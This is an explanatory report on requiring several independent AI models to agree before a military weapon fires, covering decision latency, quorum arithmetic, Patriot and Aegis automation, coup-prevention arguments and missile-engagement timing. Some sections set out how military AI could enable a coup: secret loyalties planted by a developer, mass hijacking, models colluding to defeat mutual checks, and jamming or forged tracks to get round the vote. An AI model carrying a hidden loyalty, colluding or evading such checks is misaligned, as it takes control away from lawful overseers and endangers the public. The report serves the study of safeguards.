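# Decision latency of multi-model agreement in time-critical military engagements

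## What it means for several models to agree before a weapon fires

Armies and navies have let software run much of their air and missile defence since the 1980s, because an incoming missile leaves a crew very little time to act. A proposed safeguard for such weapons, and for automated forces in general, is a concurrence rule, which lets a weapon fire only if a set number of separate AI models each approve. The models would come from different developers, so that corrupting one of them would not be enough to use the weapons. However, waiting for the models to agree would delay the decision to fire.

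Suppose a warship's radar detects an object skimming the sea and closing fast. The ship's combat system tracks the object, classifies it as an anti-ship missile and works out a shot. Today either an officer approves that shot or the system fires on its own, depending on the mode the crew has chosen. Under a concurrence rule, the system would also send the data to three models from three companies, and it could not launch the interceptor until enough of them had approved. In an example with invented times, one model approves after 0.2 seconds, another after 0.4, and the third after 3 because it needs an image from the ship's infrared camera. The launch would then wait 3 seconds if all three had to approve, or 0.4 seconds if two were enough.

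Whether the wait for agreement matters depends on the decision latency and the time budget. Decision latency is the time from when the needed data are available to when a decision to fire or hold takes effect. The time budget is the longest delay before launch that still lets the defence stop the threat, and for a missile seen late it can be seconds or less. If the decision latency exceeds the time budget, the interceptor launches too late to stop the threat, even if the models agree to fire.

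### Variants of the rule

Unanimity requires every model to approve, while a quorum requires a set number, such as two of three. A designer can also let one model decide and another veto. Every version needs a timeout default that determines whether the system fires or holds if the required votes have not arrived by the deadline.

The rule can add delay in two ways. Each model has to compute and send its vote, and a model may first need data that the ship does not have yet, such as another radar sweep or the infrared picture in the example. If a model has the evidence it needs at time *e* and then takes time *v* to compute and deliver its vote, the vote arrives at *e* + *v*. If all the models approve, unanimity allows a launch at the largest of these sums, and a two-of-three quorum allows it at the second smallest. Under unanimity, a single "no" can end the vote sooner. Better computers reduce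 *v* but do little to reduce *e*, which depends on the sensors and on when the target comes into view.

Engineers could cut the wait for evidence by feeding every model the same sensor track. But this weakens the check, because a bad track can lead all the models to make the same mistake, which is called a common-cause error.

The variants also differ in how many models an attacker must control. A false shot is a shot at something the weapon should have left alone. A false hold is a failure to fire at a real threat because the models rejected the shot or approved it too late. With *n* models and a quorum of *k*, an attacker must control *k* models to cause a false shot and *n* − *k* + 1 to cause a false hold.

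| Rule | Launch waits for | Corrupted models needed for a false shot | Corrupted models needed for a false hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, three models | The slowest approval | 3 | 1 |
| Quorum, two of three | The second approval | 2 | 2 |
| One model decides, another can veto | Both answers | 2 | 1 |

These counts assume that the honest models judge correctly and that a missing vote counts as a refusal. They don't apply if the timeout default is "fire", because an attacker who controls the software that proposes targets then needs only to jam the links to the voting models and wait for the deadline. If the default is "hold", an enemy can stop the ship from firing by jamming the same links.

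### The coup-prevention argument

The rule comes more from worry about coups than from missile defence. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) analyses how a small group might use advanced AI to take over a state. It starts from the observation that coup leaders today have to persuade some soldiers to take part, and that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. If robots and drones replaced the soldiers, coup leaders would no longer need to persuade troops to join.

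Forethought describes four ways military AI could enable a coup. A head of state or a general could obtain weapons that put one person's orders above the law. A developer could build in a secret loyalty, so that the systems pass every test and turn on the state only after deployment. Hackers could seize many systems at once. Or someone with exclusive access to powerful AI could build a private force quickly and secretly. The plotters would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

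An independent second model partly replaces the soldier who refuses an order, and it helps against some of these routes more than others. It works best against a secret loyalty, provided that only one of the voting models has it. It does not stop a leader who has openly had every model trained to obey, because every model then votes yes. Its value against hackers depends on whether the models, and the links between them, share a flaw. Forethought thinks shared flaws are likely if AI from a single project ends up designing most military systems. A second model also gives no protection against someone building a private army, who would leave out the rule that models must agree.

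Forethought recommends a looser arrangement, in which governments obtain military AI from several independent providers, so that if one provider had subverted its systems, those systems alone could not carry out a coup. Forethought calls this "balance of production". It adds that different AI projects must also supply the AI that designs and pilots the weapons, because a single project that supplied every weapons maker could subvert everything they make.

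Other recommendations concern human oversight. Different officers could command separate groups of weapons, or large groups could act together only on orders approved by several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. Forethought also wants a hard-coded off-switch under human control. It comes closest to a concurrence rule when it argues against merging all AI development into one project. There it notes that rival projects of similar ability could deploy AI systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings.

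Forethought's measures do not include a vote between models before each shot. Balance of production divides the fleet among suppliers. If a disloyal supplier had built a third of a country's drones, those drones could still fire, but the rest would not join in and might fight back. A concurrence rule requires several models to agree before any drone fires. It would stop the disloyal third from firing at all, as long as something other than the disloyal supplier's own software enforced it. This protection is stronger, but it adds delay during an engagement, when there is least time to spare. Buying from three suppliers adds no such delay, and officials can approve an order long before any radar detects a target. A vote on each shot has to fit inside the time budget, and support for Forethought's measures does not by itself settle whether such a vote is worthwhile.

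The risk of accidents is another argument for requiring several models to agree. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers along a front are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, but that identical software can. He warns that this could lead to mass fratricide, meaning mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. Models from different developers might restore some of the variety in a human force's mistakes, but how much depends on how far the models' errors differ.

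### Where a vote would sit

An engagement is a series of steps that ends in an attack. Military writers call it a "detect-to-engage" sequence or kill chain, as Robert Work explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Documents divide the sequence slightly differently, but eight steps cover it.

After the radar detects something, the combat system tracks it by linking successive radar returns from the same moving object. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article from one of the US Navy's warfare centres, describes how software in Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, merges data from several sensors into a single track file. The system then classifies the object, for example as a missile or an aircraft. A person or a system must also identify it, which means determining whose it is and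 whether it is hostile. Radar can do much of the classifying, but identification often needs other information, including what the crew knows about the situation.

The decision comes next. For this stage, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the specification that governs the US Navy's combat-system manuals, has a heading called "threat evaluation and weapon pairing", which means judging which threats matter and matching each to a weapon. The ship then launches the missile, guides it to the target, and assesses whether it hit.

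The models would vote between the decision to fire and the launch. By that point the system has a track, an identity and a firing solution, so the models can approve firing a specific weapon at a specific track immediately. However, a delay here is harder to absorb because the earlier steps have already used part of the available time. The models could vote earlier on identification alone, but that vote would not approve a shot. A vote after launch makes sense only with missiles that accept an abort command in flight, as Patriot's do.

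If the first interceptor misses, the agreement rule has to specify whether the earlier approval covers a second shot or the models vote again. In a raid by twenty missiles, it has to specify whether the models vote separately on each missile. Models that receive only the merged track file also receive any error in it. To check the track, they would need the underlying sensor data and time to process it.

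### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system already uses a second opinion, though it comes from a person rather than another model. The fullest insider account is *Patriot Wars* by John Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with the system on and off since the late 1970s.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot prepares the engagement but does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. Both are concurrence rules of a sort, with the software and the operator as the two voters. They differ in the timeout default, which is what Patriot does if the operator does not respond.

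An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to meet the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would accept a great deal of risk. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, where software can much more easily mistake one kind of track for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use automatic mode.

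Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Hawley considers those engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on that mode in the years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the invasion, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

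Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is close to all-or-nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. To add votes from AI models, engineers would have to build such a point into the software or put a gate outside it at the launcher, roughly as commanders improvised in 2003 by keeping launchers on standby.

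### Aegis and its pre-set criteria

The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), an official fact file, describes Aegis as automated "from detection to kill". Rich Calabrese, a director at the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, told The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* that Aegis could in theory operate fully autonomously, and that its users choose how far to trust it. He said engagements now move so fast that operators often supervise through "command by negation", meaning the action goes ahead unless they cancel it. Newer software shows operators probabilities and the reasons for its selections, which gives them some basis for cancelling.

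Independent descriptions are consistent with the manufacturer's account, even though a manufacturer has a motive to overstate its automation. Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, groups Aegis and Patriot as human-supervised systems whose automatic modes exist for raids too large for human operators to handle. Both can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the area. Watermolen describes a less automated arrangement, in which operators select the weapon while software calculates the timing and the intercept point. These accounts are compatible because they describe different settings of one system.

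In an automatic mode, people make much of the decision to fire in advance. Crews of US warships enter what the Navy calls doctrine, instructions that select and adjust the combat system's automated reactions to threats. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, which covers ship combat systems in general and not only Aegis, requires the manuals to explain this function. For example, an officer might instruct the system to engage any track that is above a set speed, below a set altitude and heading for the ship. The officer has then approved every shot of that kind before any particular target exists.

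The name "Auto Special", used for the most automatic setting on Aegis, should be treated with some caution. An anonymous web page, *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, describes it as a mode in which the ship engages all detected threats without human authorisation, for cases where incoming weapons arrive too fast for people to decide. The same page attributes the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, which killed 290 people, to misidentification by an autonomous weapon, whereas Work blames cognitive overload among the human commanders of the USS Vincennes, the ship that fired. That disagreement is a reason not to rely on the page for details. Work and Calabrese are reliable sources for the existence of a supervised automatic mode on Aegis, but neither gives the name "Auto Special" or the exact conditions the page describes.

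### Conventional software and frontier models

The firing logic in Patriot and Aegis is conventional code, although people sometimes cite both systems as proof that AI already decides when to fire. A 2026 paper on autonomous weapons from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) distinguishes such code from AI, quoting a journalist's description of "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes". A given input produces a given output, and engineers can trace why. A machine-learning model gets its decision rules from training data, and its behaviour is hard to predict when conditions differ from that data. The distinction is now less clear in Aegis, because Watermolen reports that machine learning helps its radars pick out threats from background noise. This happens at the detection step, some way upstream of the decision to fire.

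Frontier models, the large general-purpose systems from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have entered warfare in a different role. According to press reports cited by ARI, Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven, a US military system for finding and processing targets, during the 2026 war with Iran. Helping staff work through a list of targets is a different job from approving an interceptor against a missile already in flight.

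A rule that models from different developers must agree would therefore require a new layer on top of Patriot or Aegis, since crews have no existing setting for it. Any of the voting models could be a small classifier that a separate company had trained on radar data, which would probably answer sooner than a frontier model.

*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) collects public information on 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Its discussion of automation in Patriot, Aegis and Israel's Iron Dome and Arrow covers how tasks are split between one combat system and its human crew, and does not mention approval from models by separate developers. People can have a small role in other systems in the catalogue. The operator of France's Crotale has only a time-limited veto, and the head of India's defence research agency described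 a missile shield in which people would be needed only to abort. Watts and Bode warn that many capabilities of these systems are secret, and their catalogue dates from early 2021, so some military may since have built a weapon that requires approval from several models.

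## Three views on requiring agreement in fast engagements

Few people have argued in print about whether several AI models should have to agree before an air defence weapon fires. Most of the premises below come from a much larger debate about how closely a person must control each use of a weapon. That debate has reached the US Senate, where Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Applying these premises to votes between models takes an extra step of reasoning, because software answers faster than people and makes different mistakes.

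Fast engagements came up in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in the winter of 2025–26. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported two versions of an exchange about incoming missiles. According to people familiar with the administration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that officials should check with the company during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft of its contract had allowed missile defence. A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) an account like the administration's, with an intercontinental missile as the example. Whichever version is right, neither side defended a rule requiring a commander to ask for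 permission while a missile is in flight.

### View one: fast defence cannot afford agreement

People who hold this view would drop the concurrence rule for any weapon that has to react within seconds. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some threats leave less time than a vote takes.
2. An approval that arrives too late has the same result as a refusal, because the missile hits either way.
3. A force that waits for agreement loses to a force that does not.

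Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, holds something close to this view. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which he imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at, but an autonomous system could respond at low risk. He also asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He gave the news site Pirate Wires a version in which hundreds of drones attack at night and no human could stop them. Michael was objecting to a company's terms of use, so applying his argument to votes between models is an inference.

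Naval writers describe similar pressure. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan said today's challenge is supersonic missiles that skim the sea. War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning* argues that hypersonic missiles make it nearly impossible for human teams to take in the information, let alone respond.

The main weakness of the claim about time is that all of this evidence is about people. Ninety seconds, though very little time for a chain of officers, is a great deal for three computers. A supporter of the claim can answer that the vote never gets the whole 90 seconds, because the earlier steps of the engagement use some of it, the interceptor needs time to fly, and the crew would like time for a second shot. An enemy who knew about the vote would also look for attacks that leave too little time for it, for example by flying missiles lower so that the radar detects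 them later. The defence also has to plan for the delay of its slowest votes, called tail latency, because a delay that affects one shot in a hundred is likely to occur in a large raid.

The claim that a late approval equals a refusal is too strong for a ship with several layers of defence. A vote that comes too late for a long-range interceptor may still be in time for a short-range missile or a gun, so the ship loses one chance to shoot but may well survive. Layers help most when few missiles are coming, because the inner layer can deal with only a few at once and a large raid may send more than that past the outer one. Michael's sleeping soldiers may have no defence other than the laser.

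This premise also leaves out the harm a mistaken shot could do. Michael argues that the harm depends on where the shot takes place. He called an autonomous response in space low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". That is persuasive for a warhead above the atmosphere, where there are no airliners. It is much less persuasive at lower altitudes, because it assumes that the system has correctly identified an attacker, which is what the vote is meant to check.

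One argument against requiring agreement is that a force that waits will lose. Michael tied his case for autonomy to competition with China, which could build the same kinds of drone swarms. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) gives the example of two allied teams that receive the same intelligence. One fires at once on the AI's recommendation, while the other waits for a human to review it, so the strike comes late and the aircraft waste fuel. Still, Kreps concludes that speed is necessary but not sufficient for an advantage, because forces that adopt AI faster than they can train for it become harder to coordinate. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research centre, adds that opposing AI systems reacting to each other in fractions of a second could escalate a conflict without anyone intending it.

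A supporter of view one can accept both points for offensive weapons and still maintain that shooting down an incoming missile does not escalate the conflict. The supporter might add that this would be wrong only if the target turned out to be something else. That is the difficulty, because a quick shot at a crewed aircraft could itself start the escalation.

### View two: agreement can be made fast enough

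On this view the rule should cover every weapon, and engineers should make the vote fast. The premises are:

1. Models can vote in parallel and at machine speed, so a third voter need not add much delay.
2. People and sensors cause most of the delay in an engagement.
3. Wrong shots also cost battles.
4. Models from different developers will catch wrong shots that a single model would make.

Supporters tend to leave the last premise unstated, but without it the vote gains nothing.

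This view is mostly reconstructed from work in reliability engineering and AI safety. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes a design in which several identical components do the same job and the system accepts a result only if they agree. A person can review disagreements. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) argues that militaries need diverse models for the same task, because a single shared model is a predictable point of failure. A forum post, *preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, comes closest to a concurrence rule. It proposes that independently developed AI systems monitor one another and that significant actions require several of them to agree.

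The speed of voting depends on what kind of model votes. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon advisers, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that software on board a weapon needs narrow, well-bounded functions. They think it is unclear what a large language model would add, and they expect it would greatly increase the testing required. But a narrow classifier can judge only whether a track looks like a missile, and the coup-prevention argument seems to require a voter that can tell whether the order to switch on the air defences came from a lawful government.

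The reply is that a narrow check may be enough for self-defence. If the voting models approve firing only at missiles, plotters cannot use the weapon against aircraft, and no model has to understand politics. This works as long as the plotters cannot make an aircraft's track look like a missile's.

Scharre offers some support for the premise about people and sensors. In a passage that ARI quotes, he writes that for many applications a person could stay in the loop without much delay, since the person only authorises the target and the weapon guides itself. If a person can fit into the sequence, several computers probably can too. But the fastest engagements already run without a person. Once a crew has put Patriot or Aegis into an automatic mode, there is no human delay, and the vote could be the largest avoidable delay left. If a model needs its own sensor reading of the target, the vote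 also accounts for some of the sensor delay. Supporters reply that the models can start while the system is still refining the track, so much of the voting happens during a wait that would occur anyway.

Critics of the premise about wrong shots can point out that a false shot at a fighter may kill one or two people, while a false hold may sink a ship with hundreds aboard. A commander could reasonably accept several false shots to avoid one false hold. The reply is that frequency also matters. Most tracks in busy airspace are harmless, so even a low error rate can produce many false shots. False shots can also lead to false holds later by changing how commanders use the weapon. The Patriot launchers that commanders kept on standby in 2003 could not fire until someone brought them back to readiness.

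Separate models may also fail to catch each other's mistakes. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* observes that there is often only one "best" model for a given set of data. The other voting models may then be worse, and their errors would block good shots. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, stress how badly AI weapons can perform outside their training data. Models that three companies trained on the same peacetime radar recordings might therefore all fail on the first day of a war, so a supporter of view two would have to require different data as well as different companies.

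Some critics expect the models to collude. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* calls this a familiar objection to having very capable AI systems check each other, and suggests that robust ways to prevent collusion would overcome it. Collusion is a smaller worry with narrow classifiers, which receive a track and return yes or no. They could still share a hidden trigger if someone had tampered with all of them.

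### View three: agreement belongs elsewhere

The remaining view would require agreement for slower decisions and exempt last-ditch defence against missiles. Its premises are:

1. The decisions that matter most for misuse come before the engagement. They include choosing the system's mode, setting its firing criteria and ordering offensive strikes.
2. Those decisions leave time for several models to vote.
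3. Short-range defence against missiles is of little use for seizing power.
4. A rule can exempt such defence without the exemption spreading to other weapons.

ARI has published the nearest equivalent to view three, with a person deciding instead of a panel of models. It wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made that necessary, if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt as a category. Anyone who wanted to remove the person would have to justify it. Anthropic's stated position in its dispute with the Pentagon also combined a general restriction with an exemption for missile defence.

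Several writers on human control would also move approval earlier. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that approving a specific strike comes too late, because by then software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Approving every earlier step would sacrifice speed, so they want commanders to build their intentions and limits into the software beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) likewise want humans to shift from controlling each act to commanding, which includes stating the aim and the acceptable risk. The US Navy has applied a similar principle to ballistic missile defence. The Heritage Foundation's older paper *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* describes central planning with decentralised execution, so that commanders can react within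 very short timelines.

Some proposals for preventing coups would also slow decisions. Forethought suggests requiring more approvers for larger changes to the objectives of autonomous forces. Its later article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, notes that South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. The article adds geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area, to Forethought's earlier ideas of shared approval and divided command. It concedes that such rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition. One way to address these concerns is to exempt the fastest defences from such rules.

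Early approval is risky because it covers a category of shots before any target exists. If several models approve automatic mode for one night, a disloyal combat system could invent a track that meets the firing criteria and fire without another vote by the models. Supporters can limit the harm by making each approval expire after a few hours and apply only within a stated area, but this may not be enough, since a coup might take only a few hours and involve only one city.

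The earlier decisions do not always leave time for a vote either. A ship surprised in semi-automatic mode may have to switch to automatic mode within seconds, and a mobile missile launcher may drive away before several models approve a strike on it. The models could approve in advance the conditions under which the ship's crew may switch modes. A strike on a moving launcher is harder to exempt from the vote, because the same kind of weapon could hit a government convoy.

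### Whether defensive systems matter for a coup

View three depends heavily on the premise that missile defence is of little use for seizing power. Plotters need to arrest ministers, hold buildings and control streets, and a gun that shoots at fast objects heading for a ship does none of these things. A rule meant to prevent coups can therefore exempt such guns.

The reply starts from Forethought's points that a small force can win if other units stay out, and that coups often succeed by looking inevitable, which discourages opposition. Forethought does not apply either point to air defence or jamming, so the rest of the reply is a reconstruction.

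An air defence battery near the capital could keep other forces from intervening by grounding loyal aircraft and stopping troops from flying in. It could also stop the head of government from flying out. The battery might not have to fire, because the threat alone might keep pilots on the ground. Jamming could help make the coup look inevitable. If the government cannot broadcast and loyal commanders cannot reach one another, each unit may assume that the others have given up. A jammer exempt from the vote could also cut the voting links of every other weapon. If those weapons hold fire by default when a vote times out, this could stop the loyal forces from firing theirs.

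Supporters of view three can answer by narrowing the exemption to weapons that cannot close an airspace. A ship's short-range gun would qualify, but a jammer would not, and neither would Patriot, which can shoot down aircraft over a wide area. The limit should come from the hardware where possible, because whoever controls the software could remove a setting that restricts a long-range interceptor to missile targets. Even a short-range weapon could stop flights if someone parked it beside a runway, so the exemption would have to restrict location too.

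Counter-drone defence is the hardest case. Michael's laser, which protects sleeping soldiers from small drones, is among the most sympathetic candidates for an exemption, and such a weapon looks harmless to democracy when used against today's armies. But it may also be among the most useful to plotters if drones replace soldiers, as Forethought fears. The loyal forces coming to rescue a government would then consist partly of drones, and plotters could use counter-drone weapons to keep them out.

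A disloyal defence could also help a coup by not firing when the plotters' missiles are headed for a loyal headquarters. A rule that requires agreement to fire would not prevent this, and requiring unanimity would make it easier, because a single disloyal model could block the shot. This somewhat strengthens the case for exempting the last layer of defence from the rule.

On balance, the premise holds for short-range guns on warships and fails for long-range air defence and jamming. For counter-drone weapons, it depends on how much armies come to rely on drones.

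Even a carefully defined exemption can widen. Michael says that Anthropic granted him an exception for the hypersonic missile and then another for the drone swarm. He could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years, so he decided that exceptions don't work, and the Pentagon began to insist on all lawful uses. A Pentagon official made the same complaint to Albergotti: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." ARI describes a slower process, in which decades of automated air defence have made a smaller human role seem normal.

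Anthropic disputes parts of Michael's account. It says every draft allowed missile defence, which would suggest a standing exemption rather than favours granted case by case. Supporters of view three can also argue that a legal limit tied to a weapon's range and targets is harder to widen than a contract still under negotiation. They might add that if a rule with no exemptions fails once against a real missile, the military may drop it for every weapon.

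### Four disputed questions

The views part on four questions of fact:

1. How much time does an engagement leave for a vote? View one needs some important threats to leave almost none, and view two needs nearly all of them to leave enough.
2. How long do several models take to agree, including their slowest votes and any wait for extra sensor data?
3. How many false shots would agreement prevent, and how many false holds would it cause? If the models mostly make the same mistakes, even a very fast vote has little value.
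4. Would a military keep the rule when a rival has no such rule? View one predicts that it would not, while view three counts on an exemption for the fastest weapons to protect the rule everywhere else.

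## How much time an engagement leaves

When a missile flies a few metres above the sea, the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is perhaps half a minute from impact. The entire defence, including any vote between models, has to fit into that half-minute. Other threats leave anything from a millionth of a second to several minutes, and flight time is a poor guide to how much of that flight a vote could use.

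### A missile skimming the sea

Radar waves bend slightly downwards as they pass through air, so a radar can reach a little beyond the visible horizon. Engineers usually allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it really is. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* uses that method, which reduces to a short formula, with both heights in metres:

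radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

With an antenna 16 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the horizon is 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or 25.7 km. A missile flying at 0.85 km/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, covers that distance in 30 s.

The ship has to launch well before those 30 s run out. The interceptor must meet the missile at some minimum distance, partly because debris from a very close intercept can still hit the ship, as Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, warned in 1993. Call the detection range *R_d*, the minimum intercept range *R_m*, the missile's speed *v_t* and the interceptor's speed *v_i*. The missile reaches the minimum range (*R_d* − *R_m*) / *v_t* after detection, and the interceptor needs *R_m* / *v_i* to fly there. The latest useful launch, counted from detection, is therefore:

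(*R_d* − *R_m*) / *v_t* − *R_m* / *v_i*

For an interceptor speed of 0.9 km/s and a minimum range of 2 km, the formula gives 27.9 − 2.2, or 25.7 s. (The horizon is also 25.7 km away, by coincidence.) Suppose all the other steps before launch, from forming a track to readying the launcher, take 10 s. The models then have 15.7 s to agree, if one shot is enough.

These values are invented, and the formula overestimates how much time the defence has to decide. It assumes the interceptor flies at full speed from launch, but a real one has to accelerate and often has to turn towards its target.

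### Losing the second shot

A commander would rather have time for two shots and fire the second only if the first misses. Without a vote, the ship in this example launches an interceptor 10 s after detection, when the missile is 17.2 km away. The interceptor and missile close at 1.75 km/s and meet 9.8 s later, 8.8 km from the ship. If the interceptor misses and the crew takes 2 s to confirm the miss, the second launch comes 21.8 s after detection, 3.8 s before the deadline.

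A delay to the first launch delays the second by only about half as much, because the missile has come closer and the first interceptor takes less time to reach it. The models can therefore take 7.4 s to vote, rather than 3.8 s, if one approval covers both shots. If they have to vote again before the second shot, each vote can take only 2.5 s.

If each shot has a 70% chance of destroying the missile, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, the delay has these effects:

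| Delay that the vote adds before the first shot | Shots the ship can fire in sequence | Chance that the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7.4 s | 2 | 9% |
| 7.4 to 15.7 s | 1 | 30% |
| More than 15.7 s | 0 | 100% |

The missile's chance of getting through rises in steps as the vote takes longer. It is the same for a 7 s vote as for a half-second vote, but more than three times as high for an 8 s vote.

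This makes the average delay a poor measure of a voting system. Suppose a system took 1 s in 95 engagements out of 100 and 9 s in the other five. The ship would lose its second shot in those five, but the missile's overall chance of getting through would rise only from 9% to about 10%. A system that always took 8 s would raise it to 30%. An engineer would therefore want to know how often the vote takes longer than 7.4 s. How much longer matters little until the vote takes 15.7 s.

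In a real engagement the steps would be less sharp, because nobody knows the detection range in advance. If the radar detects the missile 3 km closer than expected, both limits fall by 3.5 s.

A crew can also fire two interceptors at once, and The War Zone's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles* describes at least two per incoming threat as typical. Firing a pair together keeps the missile's chance of getting through at 9% until the last useful launch, so the vote could take the full 15.7 s without raising that chance. But the crew then uses two interceptors even when one would have been enough. Each can cost up to $4 million, and a US destroyer has only 90 to 96 launch cells, which also hold other weapons. Two interceptors fired together may also miss for the same reason, such as a bad track.

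Losing a shot matters more in a raid. In *Integrated Ship Defense* (2001), Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, who worked on the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, calculated the chance of stopping a whole raid by multiplying together the chances of stopping each missile. If each shot has a 70% chance of stopping a missile, a ship that gets two shots at each of four missiles would stop them all 69% of the time. With one shot at each, it would stop them all 24% of the time.

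Neither result would meet the typical requirement, which Prengaman and colleagues put at a 99.5% chance of defeating each missile. Reaching that takes about three engagements with realistic weapons. Ships reach such figures by adding decoys and guns, which may defeat a missile that gets past the interceptors.

### Faster missiles and later detection

The missile's speed changes the result more than anything else. Anti-ship cruise missiles are generally subsonic, according to *The Emergence of Cruise and Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile Threats* (Stokes, 2016), a paper by an officer at the Canadian Forces College. If the missile in the example flew at 0.28 km/s, the models would have 67 s to vote before the ship lost the chance of a second shot. Against most cruise missiles now in service, a vote that takes a few seconds would use only a small part of the available time.

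Prengaman and colleagues considered a harder case, in which radar detects a supersonic missile about 18.5 km away, 20 s before impact. They put a typical manual decision at 15 s and concluded that a person could not take part. At that range and speed, with the same interceptor and 10 s of other steps as before, the models would have 5.6 s to vote before the only shot. Even without a vote, the ship would have no second shot, because it would have to launch the first within about 7 s of detection and the other steps take 10 s.

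Hypersonic missiles leave even less time. Stokes imagines one flying at Mach 8 that radar detects at 30 km, and puts the time to impact at under 10 s, though it is about 11 s if Mach 8 is calculated from the speed of sound near sea level. The latest useful launch is then 8 s after detection. A ship whose other steps take 10 s would launch too late even without the vote. The length of the vote would decide whether the ship could shoot in time only if its engineers first shortened those steps.

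Against the missile in the main example, each extra kilometre of detection range gives the defender about 1.2 s more. Raising the antenna from 16 m to 30 m would add about 7 s, roughly as much as the whole allowance for a vote with two shots. An attacker could cut the available time by 4 s by flying the missile 2 m above the waves instead of 5 m, because it would appear 3.4 km closer.

Weather also moves the radar horizon. Some layers of air trap radar waves near the surface and let a radar reach much further than usual. Prengaman and colleagues describe a sea trial in which such a layer brought back echoes from several hundred miles away. These appeared on the radar as if they were close to the ship, so the system had many false alarms to sort through.

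Voting can start only some time after the missile crosses the horizon, because the combat system needs more than one detection to form a track worth shooting at, and a rotating radar may take several seconds between sweeps. The Ship Self-Defense System scores each track by how rarely its sensors would produce a false track of that quality. Each further detection raises the score and each miss lowers it, and the system fires automatically only when the score passes a threshold officers set beforehand. When a track near the ship scores too low, the system points a fire-control radar at it to get much faster updates.

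The ship therefore already uses some of the available time to become more certain before it fires. Its officers can select a "Sensitive" setting, which makes the ship fire sooner, on a weaker track, but slightly increases the number of false shots. The designers also accepted more errors in return for speed, allowing a hundred times as many false actions for quick-reaction shots as for normal automatic missile launches.

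A vote between models would take up time that the ship could otherwise spend waiting for more detections. A navy could lower the track threshold, start the vote sooner and rely on the models to reject the extra false tracks. The value of doing so depends on whether the models receive information that the track score leaves out. If they receive only the same radar returns, the ship would probably do better to wait for another detection.

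### Ballistic missiles fired at ships

The best public testimony on timing comes from the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen fired anti-ship ballistic missiles at merchant ships and US destroyers from late 2023. Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney, told reporters in May 2024 that in those engagements, "from start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". In that time, the crew had to detect the missile, work out whether it was coming towards them and within reach of their weapons, and make sure nobody was out on deck (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*).

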